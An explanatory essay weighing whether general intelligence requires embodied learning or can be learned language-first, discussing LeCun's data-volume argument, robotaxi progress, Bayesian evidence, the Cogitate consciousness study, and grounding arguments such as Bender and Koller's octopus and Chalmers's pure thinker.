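# Cheap experiments to test whether general intelligence needs a body or can be learned from language first

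## The dispute and why driverless cars cannot settle it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can learn and reason at least as well as people do across a wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about what kind of experience it would need. Some think it must learn by acting in a physical world and observing the results, much as children and animals do. Others think it can learn most of what it needs from enough written language, and that developers can add sight, tools and robot control later.

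Yann LeCun, a New York University computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the best-known critic of the idea that general intelligence can be learned from language first. In a lecture in April 2026, he said that investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry that counts on language models reaching human-level intelligence. He called that expectation "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). LeCun had left Meta after 12 years to start AMI Labs, a company with a reported $1 billion in initial funding (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

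The opposing camp is larger. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a senior Google executive, LeCun acknowledged that many people in AI think the field already has the right approach and only needs to scale it up. Few of them still rely on text alone. Companies also train most of the leading models on images and give them tools such as web search.

LeCun mainly wants AI systems to have data from the real world, such as video and sensor readings, and to be able to predict what an action will do. A machine could get much of this by watching, so critics who sometimes treat him as a champion of robots with bodies are not quite right. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) argues that AGI requires a body and points out that LeCun's technical writing hardly mentions one.

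### What the terms mean

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adjusting its internal numbers after each prediction to make the correct token more likely. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images as well as text and produces text.

A robot policy is the software that turns what a robot senses into movements, often many times a second. Some developers build the policy on top of a VLM so that it can turn an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into arm movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

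In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score for how well it did, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In chess, the score comes only at the end of the game, so the method has to estimate how much each move contributed to the result. Developers also train language models this way, using scores from human raters or, for programs and mathematical proofs, from automatic checks.

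Grounding is a connection between symbols and what they stand for, through perception, action or some other causal link. Someone who has burned a finger has one kind of grounding for the word "hot". Philosophers have long argued about whether text alone can provide any grounding.

Embodied learning is learning from a stream of sensations that the learner's own actions change, in a physical or simulated world. The effect of the learner's actions is the most important part of this definition. A system that watches a million hours of video is not learning this way, because nothing it does alters the next frame. A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is a boundary case, because it acts and sees the result, but few people would say it has a body. Tan and Jaiswal note that researchers do not generally count even game-playing systems as embodied, although those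 systems move around in worlds with their own rules.

Text-only and language-first learning are often confused. A text-only model is trained on nothing but text, while language-first learning means training mainly on text and adding images, tools or robot control afterwards. If a text-only model cannot tell which of two stacks of blocks will fall over, that counts against the view that text is enough, but not against language-first learning, since the model could still learn this from images added later.

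People on each side also make claims of different strength:

- **The necessity claim:** general intelligence cannot be reached without embodied learning.
- **The sufficiency claim:** enough language data and compute (computing power) can produce general intelligence.
- **The efficiency claim:** one route reaches a given ability with less data, compute or money than the other.

The necessity and sufficiency claims cannot both be true, but both would be false if general intelligence could be learned from text and passive video without a body, but not from text alone. The efficiency claim is more modest, and it could hold in either direction whether or not either of the other two is true.

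### LeCun's data-volume argument

LeCun supports his position with a piece of arithmetic that he has repeated in lectures and interviews for several years. In the current version, from the slides for his Brown lecture, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, compares the text used to train a large language model with what a child's eyes send to the brain by the age of four:

- Text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes per token = 90 trillion bytes, or 90 terabytes (TB).
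- Vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second = about 115 TB.

The 2 million bytes per second come from 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second. A person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read the text. In an interview reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), LeCun gave a range of 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which he called nearly all the text publicly available online, and rounded the total to 100 TB. He concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

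The numbers are less certain than they look. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, repeats an older version in which each nerve fibre carries ten bytes a second and the child receives 50 times as much data as the largest models. In the 2026 version the child receives about 1.3 times as much, or nearly twice as much if the model has read only 20 trillion tokens. A slightly different guess about nerve fibres could erase a lead that small. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, an independent check of LeCun's earlier figures, found an estimate for the optic nerve close to the one he now uses, but added that the real information content was probably orders of magnitude lower.

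The main reply is that raw bytes are not the same as useful information. An untuned television produces a great many bytes of static that contain nothing to learn. Ordinary vision is far richer than static, but one moment looks much like the next, and a lot of the fine detail, such as the exact flicker of leaves, is of no use for predicting anything. LeCun accepts this point about detail. His own designs discard the details of a video that no system could predict and forecast only what remains, so they would throw away many of the bytes that his argument counts.

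In the version of his argument that Le recorded, LeCun grants that video is more redundant than text but says this kind of training needs that redundancy. He has a point, because a system that learns by predicting missing pieces can succeed only if the pieces it has carry some clue to the missing ones. But this shows only that video is learnable, not how much general knowledge a terabyte of it contains.

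*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from a body of data. Random noise has little epiplexity, however many bytes it fills. The paper uses the idea to help explain why training on text carries over to other tasks more broadly than training on images does. If that is right, a learner gains more from a terabyte of text than from a terabyte of images, at least with present methods. Text is also a summary, written by people with bodies, of what a very large number of them saw and did.

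Even if the calculation is right, it has little bearing on whether intelligence needs a body. It counts what enters the eye and leaves out what the child does with its hands and legs, so a child who never moved would get the same total. LeCun notes on his own slide that 16,000 hours of video is about 30 minutes' worth of uploads to YouTube, so a developer could match the four-year-old's hours of vision with recorded video. People blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they develop general intelligence.

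### How driving became the standard test

Driverless cars became part of the dispute through a series of missed forecasts. In May 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks collected several of them in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, including Elon Musk's prediction that a million Tesla cars would be able to drive themselves within a year. Brooks contrasted these with the view of Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and by then expected driverless cars to spread over 30 to 50 years.

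Brooks then argued that a machine with human-level general intelligence (AGI) should be able to drive a car, since ordinary people can. Driving does not need all of human intelligence, so he called it "a lower bound". He concluded that if driverless cars are decades away, AGI must be at least as far off.

If its premises hold, the argument shows that a system that cannot drive anywhere a person can is not yet a full AGI. It does not show that a system that can drive is one, since that system may have no other ability. More importantly for the dispute over bodies, Brooks was arguing about *when* AGI would arrive. We cannot infer from the lower bound whether the machine that finally passes will have learned from books, video or years of driving.

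LeCun uses driving to make a different point, about speed of learning. In his slides, he contrasts AI systems that pass the bar exam and prove theorems with 17-year-olds who learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and asks where his "Level-5 self-driving car" is. Level 5, the top grade on the car industry's automation scale, means a vehicle can travel on any road at any time without human help. Level 4 cars drive themselves only within set areas or conditions.

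### Where robotaxis stand in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary business in parts of the United States. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October, Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* reported 15 cities, about 4,000 cars and more than half a million paid rides a week. The company, which is far ahead of Tesla, reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

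By the end of June, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. These are the company's own figures, although it draws them from crash reports that federal rules require it to file.

In September 2026, Waymo raised $5 billion in debt to fund further expansion, on top of what had already been spent since the project began at Google. The money pays for cars, sensors, depots and staff as well as research.

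In 2019 Brooks set three conditions for a true autonomous taxi: no safety driver, paying members of the public who choose their destination, and ordinary streets shared with human drivers. At the time, no car on public roads met the first condition. Waymo's cars now meet all three inside their service areas. They are still Level 4, so LeCun's request for a Level 5 car remains unmet, and Brooks had said that limited areas would come first.

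### Why the results do not tell the two views apart

A robotaxi's success or failure has many causes besides the kind of experience its software learned from. Waymo's progress is therefore weak evidence against those who doubted AI, as is the lack of a Level 5 car against language models.

Much of the difficulty of driving comes from very rare events. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one in nearly five million. To show with 95% confidence that a new system is at least that safe, a tester would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. If crashes happen at random at the human rate, the chance of seeing none in *m* million miles is e^(−0.21*m*), which falls below 5% only when *m* exceeds about 14. The teenager's 20 hours, at 30 miles an hour, come to 600 miles. An average driver would have roughly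 a 1 in 8,000 chance of a serious crash over that distance, so a clean record is almost no evidence of safety. Society still gives the teenager a licence, but requires far more evidence of safety for a driverless car.

Part of that higher standard is legal. When a teenager has an accident, one family deals with the insurer, whereas a robotaxi company answers for software that runs in thousands of cars. Waymo must report even minor contacts, while the US road safety regulator estimates that about a third of injury crashes involving human drivers never reach the police. A company in this position will hold back cars that might already drive quite well. In 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). How quickly driverless cars spread therefore depends on a company's tolerance for risk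 as well as on what the software can do.

Driving also requires fast reactions. A car at 60 miles an hour covers about 27 metres every second and must react using its onboard computers. The largest language models run in data centres and may take seconds to work through a problem. One of them might therefore drive badly because it responds too slowly, even if it understands the physical world well enough.

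Success is just as hard to interpret, because engineers have given the cars so much help. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the safety record comes only from urban roads mapped in advance. The cars also rely on human staff who remain on call. In California, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. Neither side of the dispute proposes detailed street maps and a remote support team as a way to achieve general intelligence. A robotaxi senses and acts in the physical world, so its success is compatible with the necessity claim, but it is equally compatible with the view that driving is a narrow skill which specialists can engineer without settling anything about intelligence.

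Comparing a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with Waymo's "300 human lifetimes of driving" is unfair in two ways. First, Waymo's total covers miles its cars drove after the company judged them fit to carry passengers, so it does not measure how much practice they needed to learn. Second, the teenager's 20 hours leave out earlier experience. At LeCun's own figure of 4,000 waking hours a year, a 17-year-old has spent 68,000 hours seeing, moving and judging distances before the first lesson, and the driving practice adds only about 0.03% to that.

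Supporters of embodied learning can reasonably reply that those 68,000 hours are exactly the experience they mean. But the same years were also full of conversation and, in most cases, reading, and the teenager was born with a brain that evolution had shaped for moving around. Comparing a teenager with a taxi fleet cannot separate these influences, so it cannot show which of them lets the teenager learn to drive in 20 hours. Still, no known method can give a machine a broad, childhood-like education and then teach it to drive to a human standard in 20 hours. This may be because machines lack the right experience, or because they need better learning algorithms, in which case more experience of any kind would not close the gap.

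A cheaper test would need to vary a learner's experience while keeping the learner and its budget the same. It would also need to measure abilities that show up in hundreds of trials instead of millions of miles of driving. The two camps would have to state different predictions beforehand.

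## What a result must do to favour one view over the other

A single experiment rarely tests the necessity, sufficiency and efficiency claims equally well. The table shows how four possible results would affect each claim.

| Result | Necessity claim | Sufficiency claim | Efficiency claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system reaches general intelligence from text alone | False | True | No evidence until someone compares costs |
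| A system reaches it from text and recorded video | False | Still open, since the video may have been essential | No evidence until someone compares costs |
| A text-only model fails a test of physical reasoning | Weak support | Weak evidence against | No evidence by itself |
| A learner that acts gets the same score as one that reads, with a tenth of the data | Little bearing | Little bearing | Favours embodied learning, for that ability and budget |

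### Which observations bear on which claim

The claim that general intelligence needs a body is the easiest to refute in principle, because one counterexample is enough. A generally intelligent system that had learned without a body from text, photographs and recorded video would count, although it could not show that language is enough.

People would still argue about whether the system was generally intelligent. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, uses a less demanding standard, domain-general reasoning, which means combining information about different subjects, such as places, numbers and other people's goals, in one inference. He argues that large language models can do this and that no AI system without extensive language training can. He calls the models a "possibility proof" that exposure to a lot of text can by itself produce significant cognitive abilities. That counts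 against the view that everyday reasoning needs a body, but Rothschild does not claim that these models are AGI.

Linguists similarly dispute whether children could learn grammar from what they hear or must be born knowing part of it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats language models as proof that a statistical learner can pick up rules of syntax without an innate grammar. But these models read far more than any child hears, so *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) looked at models trained on much less text. After about 10 million words, the models beat chance on the rules for what words like "him" and "himself" can refer to, as four-year-olds do. After 100 million words they were still at about 75%, whereas children reach 90% by the age of six. The claim that innate grammar is necessary therefore looks weaker than it did, but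 children still learn more efficiently. Experiments on embodiment could likewise weaken the claim that general intelligence needs a body, while still showing that learners with bodies are more efficient.

No single failure can refute the sufficiency claim, because the claim does not specify how much data and compute are enough. If a model trained on 30 trillion tokens cannot tell which stack of blocks will fall, defenders of the claim can reply that 300 trillion would do it. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, argues that to predict text as well as a person can, a model must get even the rare passages right, including those that depend on cause and effect or on what a character believes. The essay strongly favours scaling, yet it describes this argument as "admitting neither confutation nor conviction". A model that predicted well enough would have to be intelligent,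 but nobody could prove beforehand that a real model would predict that well with the text and computers available.

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the scaling hypothesis. In the weak version, a model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as compute grows. Researchers can test this, and it would be false if the curve flattened. In the strong version, new abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this version unfalsifiable because its supporters do not predict which abilities will appear or when. Supporters could make it testable by committing to numbers. For example, they could predict that a text-only model's errors on new physical puzzles will halve with every hundredfold increase in compute, and accept an early plateau as evidence against their view.

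Testing the efficiency claim requires a curve of ability against resources used for each route. A comparison at one budget can mislead because the curves may cross. Suppose that after *C* units of compute, one learner's error rate is 50% × *C*^(−0.1) and another's is 80% × *C*^(−0.2). With 10 units, the first learner is ahead, with 40% errors against 50%. The curves meet at about 110 units, and with 10,000 units the first learner makes 20% errors and the second 13%. These numbers are invented, but *The Scaling Hypothesis* points to real cases in which neural networks lost to other methods on small datasets and beat them on large ones. Cheap experiments are especially prone to this problem because they cover only the low-budget end of each curve. They should include several budgets and show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

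### How far a result should move belief

Most results refute nothing. They are just somewhat more probable if one view is right than if the other is. The likelihood ratio measures the difference: it is the probability of the result under one view divided by its probability under the other. Bayes's rule then gives the effect on belief:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

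*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* explains a closely related quantity, the Bayes factor, as a comparison of predictions. Each model assigns probabilities to the possible results in advance, and the observed result favours the model that gave it the higher probability.

Suppose someone considers the embodied and language-first views equally likely. Suppose also that the chance of AI still being unable to drive everywhere a person can is 0.9 if the embodied view is right and 0.8 if the language-first view is right. (All these probabilities are illustrative.) The second number is also high because rare events, legal risk and slow reactions would limit self-driving cars under either view. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so observing that AI still can't drive everywhere would move the odds from 1:1 to 1.125:1 and raise belief in the embodied view from 50% to about 53%.

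Suppose a cheaper test could produce a result with a probability of 0.8 under the embodied view and 0.4 under the language-first view. The ratio is 2, so that result would raise belief in the embodied view from 50% to about 67%. Six driving failures would have the same effect only if they were independent, and they would not be, because the same laws and the same rare events cause most of them.

Before running a test, researchers should also work out how much the opposite result would change belief. With the numbers above, success at driving would have a probability of 0.1 under the embodied view and 0.2 under the language-first view, so it would cut belief in the embodied view to 33%. That is a large change, but our undecided person would give success only a 15% chance. The cheaper test has a 60% chance of raising belief to 67% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 25%, so it is informative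 either way.

To calculate the ratio, someone must estimate how probable the result is under each view. If a view is too vague to allow an estimate, the result cannot count for or against it. The ratio also compares only those two views. If general intelligence needs video but not a body, a text-only model's failure may appear to favour the embodied view because the comparison left out this third possibility.

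### The Duhem–Quine problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own, because every test also relies on assumptions about the equipment, the subjects and the measurements. A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, so a researcher who likes the hypothesis can blame an assumption instead.

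When a language model fails a test, its defenders can blame many different parts of it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over puzzles in which a string of letters changes in some way and the solver must change another string similarly. One group found that language models matched or beat the average person. Critics then shuffled the order of the alphabet, saw the scores fall and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. But the scores also fit the first group's reply that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly unless they could run code.

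Supporters of embodied learning have just as many ways to explain away an unfavourable result. If a robot learns little in a month, they can say that its gripper had no sense of touch, that its learning algorithm was poor or that children take years. If a language model succeeds, they can say that it had memorised the answers, or that it learned indirectly from the bodily experience of the people who wrote the text. This last explanation may be true, but if reading about other people's actions counts as embodied learning, no system trained on human writing could be a counterexample, and the claim that intelligence needs a body becomes untestable. The definition of embodied learning used here therefore does not include reading.

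Another way to dismiss a success is to say that the machine did not do the task as people do. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". They accept that a model which looks up memorised sums cannot really add, because it would fail on new ones. But a model with a general method can add, even if no person uses that method.

Some of these excuses are correct, so researchers cannot ban them, but they can require that an excuse lead to a new test. Millière and Rathkopf give an example. In an earlier study, people had done better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. If this explained the gap, a few worked examples in the prompt should close it. Lampinen added them, and the models did as well as people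 or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced.

The same procedure can test a suspicious success. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that high accuracy on a grammar test does not establish knowledge of grammar if a shallow rule of thumb would produce the same answers. An experimenter who suspects such a rule should write new items on which it gives the wrong answer and see whether the score falls sharply.

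### Controls

Good controls rule out the most common objections to a result before the experiment starts. The most basic control is a matched budget, since otherwise one learner may win simply because it got more data or compute. Researchers still have to choose what to match. Rothschild estimates that 30 seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes and the whole of *War and Peace* about 3, so matching by bytes would give one learner a long novel and the other about half a minute of video. Matching by compute is usually fairer, but it can leave out earlier training. If the language learner starts from a model that a large company has already trained, while the robot learner starts from random numbers, most of the language learner's compute isn't counted.

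Training data can contaminate a result in two ways. It may contain the test questions, in which case a high score shows only memorization. It may also contain experience that the model is supposed to lack. For instance, a "text-only" model may have been built on one already trained on images, or trained on text that an image-trained model produced. Researchers can deal with the first problem by writing new questions after training ends. To rule out the second, they need to know everything that went into the model, which often means training a small one themselves.

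People and machines also need **equal interfaces**. A person who controls a robot arm by looking straight at it has a better view than a program that receives a blurry camera image, so the person should work from the same image with the same controls. The format of the questions matters too. Researchers can test grammar by asking a model which of two sentences is better, or by checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method does not require the model to understand a question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared easier and harder formats for four kinds of task, including grammar and analogies. Models scored lower with the more demanding formats, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Most cheap experiments will use such models, so an unsuitable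 question format could make a small text-trained model look as if it lacked knowledge that it has.

Researchers should train each model with several random seeds. The seed determines the model's starting numbers and usually the order of its training data, so scores can differ between runs that are otherwise identical. Suppose scores typically vary by 3 points from seed to seed (the standard deviation). The difference between two single runs then varies by about 4.2 points through chance alone, so a 4-point lead could easily be due to chance. With ten runs of each model, the difference between the averages varies by only about 1.3 points, and a 4-point lead would be hard to explain as chance.

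**Held-out tasks** are tasks that neither the learners nor their designers have used during development. Without them, the designers will gradually adjust the system to the test, even if they never train on it. Neither camp would be surprised if a learner that had practised in a simulated kitchen did better at kitchen tasks than one that had only read about kitchens. Because the dispute is about *general* intelligence, it would be more interesting if kitchen practice also improved the learner's answers about tides or family trees.

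Finally, researchers should publish their **predictions and chosen measure in advance**. Otherwise each camp can pick the measure that suits it after seeing the results. Suppose a model improves steadily at arithmetic, from 80% of digits right to 90% and then 99%. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, and errors are independent, its score goes from 11% to 35% to 90%. One camp could report steady progress and the other a sudden new ability in the same model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe a real case in which an apparent jump in the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT models disappeared when researchers switched to a measure that gave partial credit. They recommend using several measures and registering the predictions and analysis beforehand.

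### How rival theorists of consciousness agreed on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design an experiment together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman began the practice in 2001. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of 12 laboratories, later organised one of the largest such collaborations, on how the brain produces conscious experience.

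It compared two theories of consciousness. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Supporters of integrated information theory identify consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain.

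Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Proponents of both theories had agreed on three predictions, with criteria for passing and failing. People who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data. For the two kinds of scan, they refined their methods on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

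Both theories made predictions that failed. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the analysis showed both bursts. The same method found the pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere, so it was able to detect it. Integrated information theorists had predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Each theory also had some successes. The back of the brain stayed active while an image was on the screen, and the prefrontal cortex carried information about whether the image was a face or an object.

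The consortium declined to name a winner, and the dispute continued. Integrated information theorists blamed their failed prediction partly on sparse measurements, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. For the workspace side, *GNW theoretical framework* objects that every image was clearly visible, so the study could not compare conscious with unconscious perception, the subject of the theory's most central predictions. Yet proponents of both theories had helped to design the experiment. Ferrante and colleagues had also noted that, because the study tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, supporters of either theory could change the location and keep the core idea.

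The argument became more hostile after the first results came out in 2023. Researchers published an open letter that called integrated information theory "pseudoscience", and more than 100 people eventually signed it, according to Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* IIT Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) argued in a later commentary, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. The theory's defenders replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact" (The New York Times, 2025).

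"People don't change their minds," Kahneman said in a lecture on adversarial collaboration. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who did not take part in the Cogitate study, told Scientific American that nobody had expected one experiment to refute a theory. He thought such work was more likely to shift the consensus among other researchers. By that standard Cogitate achieved something, because it documented specific failures that each side now has to explain.

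It did not provide an agreed way to add up the successes and failures, and Ferrante and colleagues called for one. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, had proposed treating each experiment as evidence that shifts belief by some amount, much as in the likelihood-ratio example above. A newer collaboration called INTREPID is using this approach to compare three theories, whose proponents register their predictions and how confident they are in each one.

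One of INTREPID's experiments tests how action affects perception. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which uses an illusion in which a visible object seems to disappear. Participants either move their eyes to where the object was, or keep their eyes still while the display moves so that their eyes receive the same images. Supporters of the "active inference" theory are confident that people will see the object again sooner when they move their eyes. Supporters of the other two theories expect either a similar effect or no difference, and are less sure. If there is no difference, active inference should therefore lose the most support.

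The two camps in the dispute about AI could register their predictions in the same way, by putting a probability on every possible outcome. They could also change and repeat their experiments more easily than the neuroscientists could. Cogitate took seven years from its first planning meeting to publication, and researchers cannot easily add electrodes to a patient's brain when a theorist asks for them. But if one camp blames a small model's failure on the prompt or the amount of training data, researchers can change only that and run the experiment again.

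## Arguments and theorems about learning without acting

Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued about what a mind could learn without senses or a body. They ran few experiments, but most of their arguments have testable implications. Some of the arguments are about having senses and others are about being able to act, so an argument that people cite for embodied learning may support only learning from pictures.

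### Symbol grounding

Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown words, and the reader never finds out what any of them refer to. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the corresponding problem of how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself, and not just to the people who read its output.

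Harnad thought that symbols needed a causal connection to the world through the senses. For example, "red" would have to be grounded in seeing red, as the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) puts it in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*. But a learner doesn't have to ground every word directly in the senses, because they can ground a new word through a definition if they have already grounded the words in it. A child who has seen horses and stripes can recognise a zebra after hearing that it looks like a horse with stripes.

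Harnad's argument therefore counts against text-only models but not against language-first learning, since developers could ground some words later and the model could ground the rest through definitions. To estimate how many words need direct grounding, an experimenter could teach a text-trained model to match a few hundred words to pictures, then test it on thousands more without further training. If it matches those too, a small amount of direct grounding is enough. If it has to learn each word separately, its text training has helped very little.

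### The octopus

The best-known argument against learning meaning from text is Bender and Koller's (2020) claim in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They use "form" for things like marks on a page and "meaning" for the relation between those marks and something outside language.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen life on land, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

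This works at first. When A admires a sunset, the octopus can reply that it looks like a lava lamp, and when A describes a home-made coconut catapult, "Cool idea! Great job!" is enough. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a stick and asks what to do. Bender and Koller used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to generate the octopus's replies. According to their slides, which appear in the University of Washington's *Neural language models*, GPT-2 answered "The bear is chasing me!" and, on another try, "You're not going to get away with this!" They concluded that the earlier replies had seemed meaningful only because A, a human, had made sense of them.

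*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) separates two claims in the octopus story. The first is that the octopus's messages would have no meaning of their own even if every reply were perfect. No behavioural test could check this claim, and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that it follows under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not others. The second is that the octopus would fail when A asked about objects it had never perceived, and an experiment can check this.

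GPT-2's failure to give sensible advice about bears is weak evidence for the octopus argument. Current chatbots give sensible advice, so the failure may have come from GPT-2's small size. Their success doesn't clearly refute the argument, because their training text includes survival guides, while the octopus overheard only two people chatting. Most of them were also trained on images. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, adds that the thought experiment does not specify which abilities the octopus would lack. It quotes Bender's reply that the purpose was to show what is missing from the octopus's input, not to work out when it could fool A, one of the two people.

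A fairer test would train a small model on text with every passage about bears removed, then give it a written description of bears and ask it for advice. If the model could use the description, it had lacked information, not grounding. If it could repeat the description but not apply it to a new situation, Bender and Koller's claim would look stronger.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) replies with a "statistician octopus". Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and image models do the same for pictures. The paper reports that a mathematical transformation can map the word lists onto the picture lists accurately enough to find the right picture for a word. An octopus that worked out this transformation could picture a coconut without having seen one. It would still need pictures of other things, so it would be a language-first learner rather than a text-only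 one.

### Chalmers on thinking without senses

Chalmers responds to a more general argument that language models do not think because they have no senses and genuine thought requires senses. He rejects the premise that genuine thought requires senses. He starts from a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna thought that the man would still be certain that he existed.

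Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses. It could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description seems contradictory, so he considers such a being possible unless someone discovers a hidden feature of thought that ties it to sensing. He looks at several candidates, including the theories that every concept consists partly of sensory experience and that all thinking involves the body. He finds such theories plausible for a concept like *red* but not for *two*.

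A pure thinker could not fully understand pain or loudness, or know how to ride a bicycle. Language would extend what it could think about a good deal. After reading about Barack Obama, it could think about him, because its use of the name would trace back through other people's words to the man. Chalmers regards this as a form of causal grounding that needs no senses beyond a way to take in text.

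His argument is about what is possible, and he describes it as "far from conclusive". It also doesn't cover learning, because his pure thinker can already think when the story begins. He accepts that a human born without any senses would very probably never develop thought. The argument therefore weakens the claim that intelligence needs a body by definition, but it does not show that training on text would produce intelligence.

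Chalmers proposes a test in his slides for a debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). If sensing improves thinking in general, models that also process images should beat text-only models on tasks that involve only text. He says that people would once have expected this, but the versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 with and without images usually got equal or very similar scores on exams such as those for law school. The version with images sometimes did slightly better, but this may be because its images contained extra facts.

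This counts against the idea that abstract reasoning requires sight. But OpenAI did not publish how much data or compute went into each version, so outsiders can't tell whether the amounts matched. Neither version learned by acting, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether intelligence needs a body.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a position between the two camps. They look at five established definitions of intelligence and conclude that a system with four properties would satisfy all of them. They then ask whether each property needs grounding and whether it needs a body.

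| Property | Does it need grounding? | How a program without a body could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because nothing in the symbols alone makes one situation better than another | It pursues a goal whose value comes from outside, for example from a person |
| Prediction | No | Language models already predict text very well |
| Understanding of causes | Yes | It acts in a digital environment and sees what changes |
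| Learning from experience | Yes | It learns by trial and error, as programs for chess and Go have done |

Their example is a language model told to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It could sell code fixes, compare its income from different kinds of work and do more of whatever paid best. A human helper would carry out its instructions, such as getting past a website's bot check, but contribute no ideas.

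The conclusion depends heavily on how embodiment is defined. Ma and Narayanan define it as being present in physical space. By that definition, a learner that moves around a simulated kitchen has no body, but it is embodied in the sense used in this report because its actions change what it senses. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) defines embodiment so broadly that a network router counts if it adapts to the traffic it handles. Much of the disagreement between the two papers is about words, because both hold that a system must act and learn from the response.

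Ma and Narayanan make a weaker case that understanding causes requires interaction. They point out that language models improve when they can use tools. But a calculator may help a model by doing the sums, without teaching it anything about causes. A better test would compare a model that had practised on files and programs with one that had only read records of the same sessions. If Ma and Narayanan are right, the model that practised should do better on unfamiliar problems of cause and effect.

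They also think a system could learn physical intuition, such as how objects fall, from images and sound. But they call this "extremely inefficient" compared with having a body and concede that a body may be the only practical way. An experimenter can test this claim in a simulated world, without waiting for AGI, by comparing how quickly systems learn with and without a body.

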